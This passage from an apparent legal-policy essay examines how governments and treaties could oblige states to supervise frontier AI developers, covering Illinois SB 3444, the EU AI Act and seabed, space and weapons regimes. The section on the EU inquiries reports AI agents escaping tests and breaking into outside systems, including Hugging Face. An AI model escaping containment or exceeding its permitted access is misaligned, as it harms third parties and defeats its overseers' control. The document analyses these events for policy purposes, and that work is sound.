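
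### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harm caused by its model if the developer had published a safety and transparency report and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from events such as an attack with a chemical weapon. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

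The bill would protect developers from claims of negligence (ordinary carelessness). If the gas attack had happened at a concert hall in Chicago because the developer carelessly left a filter switched off, 80 seriously injured people could sue the developer for negligence, but if there were 120, none of them could. The developer would owe less for the larger disaster, which is the reverse of what Weil recommends.

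Supporters can argue that the immunity would reward companies for publishing safety reports, and that a promise of compensation is worth little in a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. The first argument is weaker now that California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish safety information anyway. The second doesn't hold at the bill's threshold of 100 deaths, because compensation of $13 million a death would total $1.3 billion, which a company like OpenAI could pay.

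The immunity would usually apply only to claims governed by Illinois law, so the Illinois bill wouldn't protect a developer from every victim in California or abroad. Illinois residents would be the most likely to lose their claims.

### Whether blocking protection creates a stronger duty

So far the federal government could say that it has only declined to help. A ban on state AI laws would make that harder to maintain. The argument for a stronger duty goes like this:

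1. Without the ban, some states would have reduced the risk to their residents.
2. The ban stops them, so those residents face a higher risk than they otherwise would.
3. The government that imposed the ban increased the risk by its own act, so it can't describe what it did as merely failing to help.
4. It must therefore provide protection at least as good as what it took away.

The third step is sound even if one accepts Hosein's distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A man who watches a house burn with a child inside has failed to help, but if he holds back a neighbour who is about to carry the child out, most people would say that he has helped to kill the child. Similarly, Nozick's minimal state owes people protection because it stops them from protecting themselves.

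Only the first step needs evidence. In the earlier example, a company's activities caused 10 expected deaths a year and a safety rule would have halved that number. A federal government that blocked the rule without replacing it would be responsible for five expected deaths a year. If the rule only made the company publish documents, and this prevented one in fifty of the expected deaths, the government would be responsible for 0.2 a year. Because SB 53 is a modest law, blocking it might create only a modest duty, much smaller than the duty that would come from blocking a state law that required effective safeguards.

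The federal government could also have good reasons to ban state laws. Fifty different testing rules might cost a great deal without making anyone safer than one good federal rule would. That would justify replacing state laws with a federal rule, but not removing them without a replacement. The three proposals in Congress avoid this problem because none of them would override stronger state laws.

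Foreigners would have a claim too. If California had made OpenAI's models safer for its own residents, foreigners would also have been safer, and a federal ban on such state rules would remove that protection for everyone. Foreigners could then complain that the United States had exposed them to harm, which is a stronger complaint than that it had failed to help them.

American courts would probably not enforce any of this. The state-created danger doctrine protects particular people or small groups, and a federal ban would endanger the whole country. People also could not get damages from Congress for passing the ban.

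The Supreme Court has come closer to recognising a duty when a state removes victims' remedies. When it upheld New York's workers' compensation law in 1917, it doubted that a state could abolish employees' right to sue over injuries without providing a reasonable substitute. New York had provided one, so the Court didn't have to decide the question.

The issue came up again in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), when people living near planned nuclear plants challenged the Price-Anderson Act's cap on the industry's liability, then $560 million. The Court said it wasn't clear that the Constitution requires a substitute for a lost remedy, but held that Congress had provided a fair one anyway, since victims would have an assured fund and wouldn't have to prove negligence after a serious accident. SB 3444 would give victims neither of these protections. But in 2005 Congress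 barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, without creating a compensation fund, and federal appeals courts have upheld that law.

Victims in Illinois might do better under their state constitution. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a $500,000 cap on damages for pain and suffering, partly because the cap arbitrarily favoured some defendants over the people they had injured. An immunity that protects careless AI developers only when there are at least 100 victims looks open to the same challenge. If a court struck it down, though, the victims would regain only their right to sue the company, and Illinois would still owe them nothing.

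A government can also weaken a remedy by accident. California doesn't treat something as a nuisance if a statute expressly authorises it, although the Judicial Council of California notes that the legislature must have contemplated the very act that caused the injury. SB 53 doesn't authorise anyone to release a dangerous model or test one carelessly. A law that had officials approve particular tests might do so, and a developer that followed the approved procedure could then cite that approval as a defence against a suit like Bonta's. The official who approved the test would then bear some of the responsibility that the developer had lost.

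In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court also relied on a promise in the Price-Anderson Act that Congress would do whatever it considered necessary to protect the public if damages from a nuclear disaster exceeded the cap. By making that promise, Congress came close to admitting that a government that limits victims' claims owes them something in return. But Congress kept the power to decide what was necessary, and no victim could have sued to make it pay.

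## The European Union's AI Act: obligations tied to the market, not to incorporation

The European Union regulates OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell to Europeans, even though neither company is incorporated in Europe. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states and puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. It is less clear whether anyone can compel officials to enforce those duties.

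### How the Act reaches foreign companies

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. A company does this when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even free of charge. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's examples include offering the model through a cloud service, a mobile app or a chatbot on a website. Anthropic would therefore remain subject to the same rules if it reincorporated in Nevada or the Cayman Islands.

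Article 54 of the EU AI Act also requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before it sells a model there. The representative must check the technical documents, keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market, and answer questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The agent that a Delaware corporation must have in Delaware has a much smaller job, mainly accepting legal papers.

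### Duties for the most capable models

*Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model to produce certain documents, such as a public summary of its training data. The duties that bear on mass-casualty harm apply only to models with "systemic risk," which are roughly those capable enough to seriously damage health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the EU threshold.

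*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it by up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack

California's SB 53 mostly makes developers keep to safeguards they chose themselves. The EU makes mitigation itself a duty, so a developer that published a weak plan and followed it could still be breaking the law. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

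The Act covers systemic risks only "at Union level." A developer could in principle comply without considering an attack that would hurt people only in Brazil, although most safeguards that protect Europeans would protect Brazilians too.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it, and it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can make a developer's promises binding, and the result would be similar to the conditions that Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI.

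Article 101 sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer that ignores a recall request risks the same fine under Article 101, so the request is close to an order.

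### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first hard case came from AI agents that escaped from tests over the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies the day before its new powers began.

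OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Office asked whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

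As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. A company that negligently gives incomplete or misleading information can be liable for the full 3%. California's attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, and a similar response to the Commission would be risky.

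OpenAI may have a defence based on timing. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's power to fine took effect. A court might have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for an earlier breach.

### Whether the Act covers a test

The more serious dispute is over Article 2, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies were running tests when their models escaped. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. If the Act doesn't cover that model, the Commission may have no power over the most dangerous part of what happened.

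The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions," which the Act defines as a trial that someone deliberately conducts outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents did end up in the real world, but the company had meant them to stay inside the test environment.

A better argument for the Commission is that Article 55 lists "development" among the sources of risk that a developer must mitigate. That word would add little if the Act covered nothing a company does before a sale. OpenAI could answer that the word refers to the development of models that the company later sells. The Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), cites a recital, part of the Act's preamble, to support the view that models with systemic risk aren't exempt when used only internally. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it. The Commission's *General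 FAQ* also concedes that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Whether the Act covers an unreleased model may depend on how the company uses it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2 that would bring internal use within the Act, then tests them against the exemptions. One exemption covers models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. A model used to write code for products sold in the EU has another purpose, but a model used only for hacking tests may not. If that distinction holds, the Act would be weakest for experiments like the one that went wrong in July.

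The EU says its rules already give regulators the tools they need, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory is plausible, but it depends on the Court of Justice reading the exemption narrowly.

### Which incidents developers must report

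As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own requirements. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required this report but might not require reports of future incidents.

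The Act's definition of a "serious incident" explains much of the uncertainty. An AI system's malfunction counts if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The theft of data could count as harm to property, or as a breach of data protection law if the files contained personal details. The code of practice is clearer, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but a company can decline to sign it.

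An agent that escapes without doing damage seems to cause none of the results on the list. Most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California may therefore have been outside the definition. EU aviation law, by contrast, makes pilots report events that could have endangered an aircraft even if it landed safely. The Commission's reporting template does make clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which weakens one reason for not reporting.

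### Whether the Commission has to act

The Act uses "shall" for developers' duties and mostly "may" for the Commission's powers. The Commission can therefore choose whether to request a recall or impose a fine. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on another company's model can complain about the model's developer. People who merely live near a possible target have no such procedure.

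EU law has a remedy for inaction. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a claimant first calls on an EU institution to act. If the institution hasn't stated its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to go to court. Member states can bring this action freely. Private claimants have to show that the institution failed to adopt a measure addressed to them or directly concerning them as individuals. A recall order would be addressed to the developer, so other private claimants would have to show that it directly concerned them as individuals. In 1989 the Court of Justice dismissed a case brought by a Belgian banana trader who wanted to make the Commission sue France over its banana market, because the Commission had discretion over whether to sue.

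The action works better when a law sets a deadline. EU legislators had told the Commission to define by December 2013 which chemicals count as disrupting hormones. It missed the date, saying it needed to study the economic impact first. Sweden sued and won in 2015. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a comparable deadline to the AI Act in July. By August 2027 the Commission "shall adopt" rules specifying when makers of certain AI products can follow lighter requirements because other safety laws already cover them. A member state could sue if the Commission missed that deadline, but the Act sets no deadline for investigating a dangerous model.

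The Commission also has exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers. France can prosecute hackers under its criminal law, but it can't fine OpenAI for breaching Article 55, even if the Commission does nothing. The EU has a stronger moral duty to enforce these rules because it stops member states from doing so, just as a federal ban on American state AI laws would strengthen the federal government's duty to reduce the risks itself.

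### Depositors in a German bank

Suppose again that Elena is at the concert hall in Lyon, and the attacker used an American model on sale in France. The AI Office had read a report that the model could help a novice make the gas, but had done nothing. Elena wants damages for poor supervision.

Since *Francovich v. Italy* (1991), people have been able to claim damages from a member state that breaks EU law. The Court of Justice later applied essentially the same three conditions to claims against the EU itself, which Elena would have to sue because the Commission was the supervisor:

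1. The rule that officials broke was meant to give rights to individuals.
2. The breach was sufficiently serious, which usually means that officials clearly and gravely exceeded the limits of their discretion.
3. The breach directly caused the loss.

*Peter Paul v. Germany* (2004) shows how hard it is to meet the condition about individual rights. Paul and two other savers had deposits in a Düsseldorf bank that failed in 1997. Because Germany had missed the deadline for setting up the deposit guarantee that an EU directive required, a German court awarded each of them up to 20,000 ecus, the guaranteed minimum. They claimed the rest of their losses, arguing that the regulator had supervised the bank badly. Under German law, the regulator acted only in the public interest, a rule much like the American public duty rule.

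The Court of Justice held that EU law allowed Germany to keep this rule. The EU's banking directives aimed to protect depositors, but that did not give depositors a right to competent supervision. The court noted that bank supervision is complex and has to serve several interests, including the stability of the financial system.

The AI Act also aims to protect health and safety, and supervising AI is at least as complex as supervising banks, so Elena would probably lose for the same reason. She could argue that harm to her lungs is more serious than the loss of savings, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission, protects the right to life. But the court ruled similarly in a 2022 case about health. A man had sought €21 million from France, blaming his illness on illegal levels of air pollution around Paris. The court held that the EU's pollution limits protected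 the public in general and gave him no right to damages under EU law.

She also couldn't take the EU to the European Court of Human Rights, because the EU has not joined the convention. France has, but it could reply that it had no power to supervise the model.

A precise duty on officials can give individuals a right to compensation. In *Kantarev* (2018), a directive gave officials five working days to declare that a failing bank could not repay its customers. The court held that this rule gave depositors rights, so a Bulgarian depositor could claim for the loss caused by a late declaration. Legislators can also grant a right to compensation outright. In 2024 the EU rewrote its air quality law so that people can claim for damage to their health from certain intentional or negligent breaches by the authorities. The AI Act contains no equivalent right for people harmed by its supervisors'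 failures.

### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has drawn up a treaty that addresses governments' duties more directly. The EU, Britain and the United States signed its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party can apply the treaty's detailed obligations to private companies or address the risks in some other suitable way.

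The convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, but the exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights. This limit would suit the summer's incidents better than the AI Act's wording about "real world conditions," because it depends on what a test could do rather than on where the developer meant to run it.

The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it still lacked enough ratifications in late 2025. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Even in force, the treaty would not give Elena a new court to go to, because it relies on national remedies, reports and meetings of the parties.

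### Market access against incorporation

A large market gives a government a means of influencing companies and a reason to use it. In the earlier example, a company's activities caused 10 expected deaths a year. If those deaths are spread across the world in proportion to population, about 0.55 a year would occur in the EU, which has about 450 million people. A rule that halved the risk would be worth about $3.6 million a year to EU residents and less than $10,000 a year to Delaware residents.

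| What the developer does | The EU's power over its market | Delaware's power over its board |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a model in Europe | The AI Act applies | Applies |
| Sells a model everywhere except Europe | Mostly out of reach | Applies |
| Uses a model only in its own laboratory | Disputed | Applies |
| Moves its charter to Nevada | No effect | Ends |

Delaware's power doesn't depend on a sale, because directors must answer for what their company does with unreleased models as well as released ones. Delaware could require boards to put safety first in experiments, which the EU would have trouble doing. But Delaware would be controlling how directors make decisions, not inspecting the experiments.

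The sale of a model on the EU market is also a weak basis for saying that the EU helped to create a danger. The Act doesn't require official approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so the Commission's position differs from that of the Turkish authorities, who set up and authorised the rubbish tip. The EU's moral duty comes mainly from its responsibility to the people it governs and from having taken over the supervision of these models from its member states.

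Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe wouldn't necessarily protect Europeans from it. Someone in another country could use it to design a pathogen that reached Lyon within a week. Thieves could also steal a model that its developer had never sold. A developer that left Europe would lose many customers, but it could keep testing its most dangerous models in San Francisco without telling the AI Office.

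## Deep-sea mining, space and biological weapons: treaties that make states supervise companies

An AI developer can avoid most of the EU's rules by not selling in Europe. Treaties on a few other sensitive activities, however, require a particular state to supervise a company wherever it works. The fullest account of that state's duties concerns mining the Pacific seabed.

### Nauru's question

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages its minerals. A private company can explore or mine there only if it has a contract with the Authority and is sponsored by a member country, which vouches for the company and must supervise it.

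Two companies applied to explore the deep seabed in 2008. Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining. Nauru worried about what it might owe if its company caused damage. In 2010 it told the International Seabed Authority that a sponsoring state might lose "more than it actually has," whereas a country with a mine on its own land generally risks only what it already has, such as its natural environment.

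The Authority's council turned this worry into three general questions for the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The judges replied unanimously in an advisory opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The opinion isn't binding, but lawyers treat it as the leading authority on sponsoring states.

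### What a sponsoring state must do

The convention gives a sponsoring state the "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, which means the state must make its best possible efforts but doesn't breach the duty just because the company breaks a rule. More dangerous activities require more effort, and the standard can rise as scientists learn more. If a similar duty applied to AI, supervision that was good enough for the chatbots of 2023 might not be enough for agents that can break into other companies' computers.

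The Chamber left the choice of measures to each state, within limits:

- The state must pass laws and have officials enforce them, which may include actively supervising the company.
- The laws must stay in force for as long as the company's contract does, and the state should keep them up to date.
- Its environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's own.
- It must take precautions against plausible risks, make sure the company assesses its environmental impact, and let people claim compensation for pollution in its courts.

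Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state can't meet its duty to supervise a deep-sea mining company just by signing an agreement with it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber objected that such an agreement might be secret and that only the company could hold the state to it. Outsiders can't enforce California's agreement with OpenAI either. If a similar treaty covered AI, the United States would need laws, not just agreements of that kind.

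### Sponsoring states "of convenience"

Nauru and Tonga are developing countries, so the Chamber had to decide whether their duties were less demanding than a rich sponsor's. It held that the general duties are the same for all sponsoring states. Otherwise, businesses in rich countries could set up companies in poor ones to get lighter regulation, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. Shipping has a similar problem with flags of convenience, and American states compete similarly for company charters. But the Chamber accepted that the duty to take precautions can be stricter for states with more scientific and technical capability.

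As another safeguard against this, the convention requires a second state to sponsor the company too if that state or its nationals effectively control it. How much this helps depends on what counts as control. In practice, the Authority has looked at which state has legal power over a company rather than who owns it. Both Pacific companies now belong to The Metals Company, which is Canadian, but Canada sponsors neither of them. Under the Authority's approach, an AI developer could choose its supervisor by choosing where to register. Under a test based on ownership and management, both China and the Cayman Islands would have to supervise Alibaba.

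### Why a diligent state owes nothing

The Chamber concluded that a sponsoring state has to pay only if it failed in its own duty and that failure caused damage. A court can't presume that the failure caused the damage. A state that fails in its duty breaks international law even if the failure causes no damage.

Suppose a mining company causes $3 billion of damage and can pay only $500 million. If Nauru had suitable laws and enforced them properly, it would owe nothing towards the remaining $2.5 billion. If Nauru had never inspected the company's equipment, and an inspection would have prevented the accident, it could owe the full $2.5 billion.

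Some governments had argued that the sponsor should always cover what the company couldn't pay. The Chamber found that the convention does not provide for this, because a state is liable only for its own failure. It suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund to cover the unpaid losses.

The rule gives states a good reason to supervise carefully, since doing so is a complete defence. It also makes sponsorship affordable for a country like Nauru. But victims bear the loss when both the company and the state have behaved well, or when nobody can prove that better supervision would have helped.

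### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under American law, including in international waters, and The Metals Company soon announced it would seek to mine through its American subsidiary, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that observers saw this as an attempt to sidestep the Authority, which had not finished its rules for commercial mining after years of negotiation.

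Under a 1980 statute, American companies do need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to explore and a permit to mine. In January 2026 NOAA began to let companies apply for both at once, and in March the subsidiary did so for an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In September two conservation groups sued over NOAA's handling of the company's plans, alleging that the agency withheld studies of the environmental effects from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

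The Authority's council had ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking the rules. The two Pacific companies sued the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, claiming the inquiry was unfair. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued provisional orders, which EJIL: Talk! stresses do not decide who is right. Nauru, which has since renamed itself Naoero, called the ruling a unanimous decision in its company's favour. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the council extended that company's exploration contract by five years two days after the ruling.

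The Chamber had feared that companies would go to poor countries to avoid strict supervision. The Metals Company instead went to a rich one, the United States, because the United States had never joined the treaty system. The United States may supervise competently, but it isn't accountable to the Authority or the Chamber. An AI treaty without the United States would have a much larger gap, since it would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

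A sponsoring state is supposed to help the Authority supervise the company, but Nauru took the company's side against the Authority. Nauru may well be right that the inquiry was unfair. Still, a small country that hopes to earn money from a mining project has a reason to be lenient, as Delaware does with the companies it charters.

### Private companies in space

When governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States wanted to let them in. As a compromise, Article VI of the 1967 treaty allows companies to operate in space, but only with "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. It also makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. Many lawyers read this as a rule of attribution, under which a company's conduct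 counts as the state's own. A state that sponsors a seabed mining company, by contrast, is responsible only for its own failures.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state that must supervise a company, and more than one can qualify. Rocket Lab, a Delaware company, launches rockets from New Zealand and needs permission from both countries. American law requires American companies to get a licence wherever they launch, which makes it harder for them to escape supervision by going abroad. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused permission, fearing that the satellites would be too small to track. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case.

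The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out when a launching state must pay for damage caused by a space object. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, pays someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or the launch site. It must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if nobody was careless. For damage in space, such as a collision between two satellites, it must pay only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

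The victims' government brings the claim, and the convention doesn't cover the launching state's citizens. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed about C$6 million, and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

Liability without fault would greatly change a government's incentives over AI. In the earlier example, the safety rule would save an expected five lives a year worldwide, about 0.2 of them in the United States. A government that cared only about its own residents would value the rule at about $2.6 million a year. If it also had to pay $13 million for each foreign death, the rule would save it another $62 million a year.

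A government that might have to pay for damage caused by a company also has a reason to make the company share the cost. The United States requires launch companies to insure against third-party claims, up to $500 million. A state could adopt the same kind of requirement for AI developers without waiting for a treaty.

### Whether an AI model falls under the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has more than 180 parties, including the United States, China, Britain and France. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article IV obliges each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing or acquiring any of these in its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control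 anywhere.

A general-purpose AI model isn't a germ or a toxin, and its developer didn't design it to spread disease. The model itself is therefore not among the banned items, just as a microbiology textbook isn't. But Article IV also covers the steps by which somebody develops a weapon, and there is a reasonable argument that it reaches some models:

1. A state must prevent people from developing biological weapons, not only punish them for it.
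2. A model without safeguards could give a would-be attacker the expert help that he lacks.
3. If so, controlling access to that help may be necessary to prevent him from making a weapon.
4. The state must then require safeguards or restrict access to the model.

The wording supports the first step, since "prevent" would add nothing if a criminal law were enough. Governments already act on this reading when they regulate laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens for legitimate research. The third step is harder to prove. A state could reply that controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment are sufficient, or that the attacker could use a foreign model instead. The convention largely lets each state decide what is necessary, so Article IV probably requires a government to consider the danger from AI models but not to adopt any particular rule.

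The Biological Weapons Convention provides no good way to correct a government that makes bad decisions about supervising companies. It has no inspectors, and negotiations to create an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A state can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia each have a veto.

The gas attack that injured Elena would usually fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention instead. That treaty has inspectors, but they visit chemical plants and weapons sites, not AI laboratories. It forbids states to assist "anyone" to make chemical weapons and requires them to apply the same ban to people and companies. The ban would clearly cover a developer that knowingly helped the attacker, but probably not one that sold him an ordinary subscription, because assisting someone normally requires knowing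 what they are doing.

### Resolution 1540

In 2004 the Security Council extended similar duties to every UN member, including countries that had not joined the weapons treaties. It was worried about terrorists and about smugglers such as the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold nuclear technology abroad. Resolution 1540 requires states to pass and enforce laws that ban private people or groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others do so. States must also set up controls to keep such weapons from spreading, including controls over "related materials."

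Security Council Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" to include technology that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but only if international agreements cover the technology or a state has put it on its own control list. A sufficiently capable AI model seems to meet the first condition, but it must also meet the second. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, lists pathogens, equipment and some technical know-how, but it exempts information in the public domain.

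In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most capable closed AI models to such a list, its export controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. While the weights were listed, Resolution 1540 arguably obliged the United States to secure them. But a government can end this duty by changing its own list, so the duty gives the public little protection from that government.

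The resolution's more general requirement of "effective" controls doesn't depend on a list. A government that knew a model could substitute for a weapons expert, and did nothing to prevent its theft, would struggle to argue that its controls were effective. A Security Council committee reviews states' reports on their compliance, but it can't inspect a company or fine a government.

### Companies domiciled in a state

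None of these regimes bases all of a state's duties on incorporation alone. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors a treaty on rights such as health, food and work, comes closer in General Comment 24, its 2017 document on governments' duties concerning business.

The committee says states must take reasonable steps to prevent violations abroad by companies they can control. It accepts that a state may regulate companies domiciled in its territory, meaning those that are incorporated, have their central administration, or do most of their business there. A state can be in breach even if other causes contributed to the harm or its officials didn't foresee it, as long as the harm was reasonably foreseeable. This would help victims of an AI-assisted attack, because the attacker's crime is always another cause. The right to health is also relevant, because the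 treaty specifically requires states to work to prevent epidemics.

China has ratified this treaty, though not the one that General Comment 36 interprets. Britain has also ratified this treaty and extended it to the Cayman Islands, so on the committee's reading both states would have duties concerning Alibaba. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the general comment on this treaty has least force for the country where most frontier developers are based.

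### The regimes compared

| Regime | Link to the company | What the state must do | Who pays for harm | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Nationality or control, plus a decision to sponsor | Make its best efforts to secure compliance | The company, and the state if its own failure caused damage | The Authority, with disputes going to the Chamber |
| Space | National activity; for accidents, a role in the launch | Authorise and continually supervise | The launching state, without fault for damage on Earth | Other states, through diplomacy or a claims commission |
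| Biological Weapons Convention | Territory, jurisdiction or control | Take necessary measures to prohibit and prevent | No specific rule | Other states, through consultations or the Security Council |
| Resolution 1540 | Presence within the state's legal reach | Enforce effective laws and controls | No specific rule | A committee that reviews reports |
| General Comment 24 | Incorporation, central administration or main business | Take reasonable steps against foreseeable violations | Usually the company, through remedies the state provides | A committee that reviews reports and hears some complaints |

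The strictest compensation rules apply to space, where accidents are visible and states can usually identify whose object fell. An AI-assisted attack would be harder to trace, because investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, or might find that the attacker used several.

### Consent, a narrow activity and permission in advance

A demanding duty is easier to justify in the seabed and space regimes because states agreed to them by treaty, each covers a narrow activity, and companies need permission before starting. No treaty creates an AI regime with all three features.

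State consent is the hardest feature of these treaties to replace. The United States accepted responsibility for private companies in space, but it isn't bound by the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining because it refused to join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Resolution 1540 shows that the Security Council can impose duties without every country's consent, but the United States and China could each veto a similar resolution on AI.

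AI may be narrow enough to supervise if the duty covers only how companies test and secure their most capable models. That duty would be about as narrow as the duty to supervise seabed miners, because only a few companies train frontier models, probably fewer than the twenty or so that hold exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority. It would not require governments to watch the hundreds of millions of people who use models for everything from homework to medical research, which no government could do.

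Permission in advance matters because it lets a government refuse. The Chamber pointed out that the law of the sea doesn't treat a company's nationality as enough to secure compliance, so it requires a separate decision to sponsor the company. No state has to sponsor a company just because it is registered there. A similar duty is harder to base on a Delaware charter, because Delaware doesn't require founders to show that they can train AI safely. When OpenAI incorporated there in 2015, nobody could have assessed the models it would be testing in 2026.

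None of these instruments combines states' consent, a narrow subject and a requirement to get permission in advance. The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind states by their consent once it took effect, but it covers AI of all kinds and doesn't require permission in advance. States have consented to the weapons treaties, which cover a narrow subject, but those treaties don't require anyone to approve a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act isn't a treaty between states, and it lets developers release such models without approval.

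Governments could write a treaty with all three features. Its members could forbid companies to train models above a certain size without certificates from both the state of incorporation and the state where the managers work. OpenAI would need both certificates from the United States, while Alibaba would need one from China and one from Britain, because it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. Britain would probably refuse unless China let British officials inspect Alibaba's laboratories.

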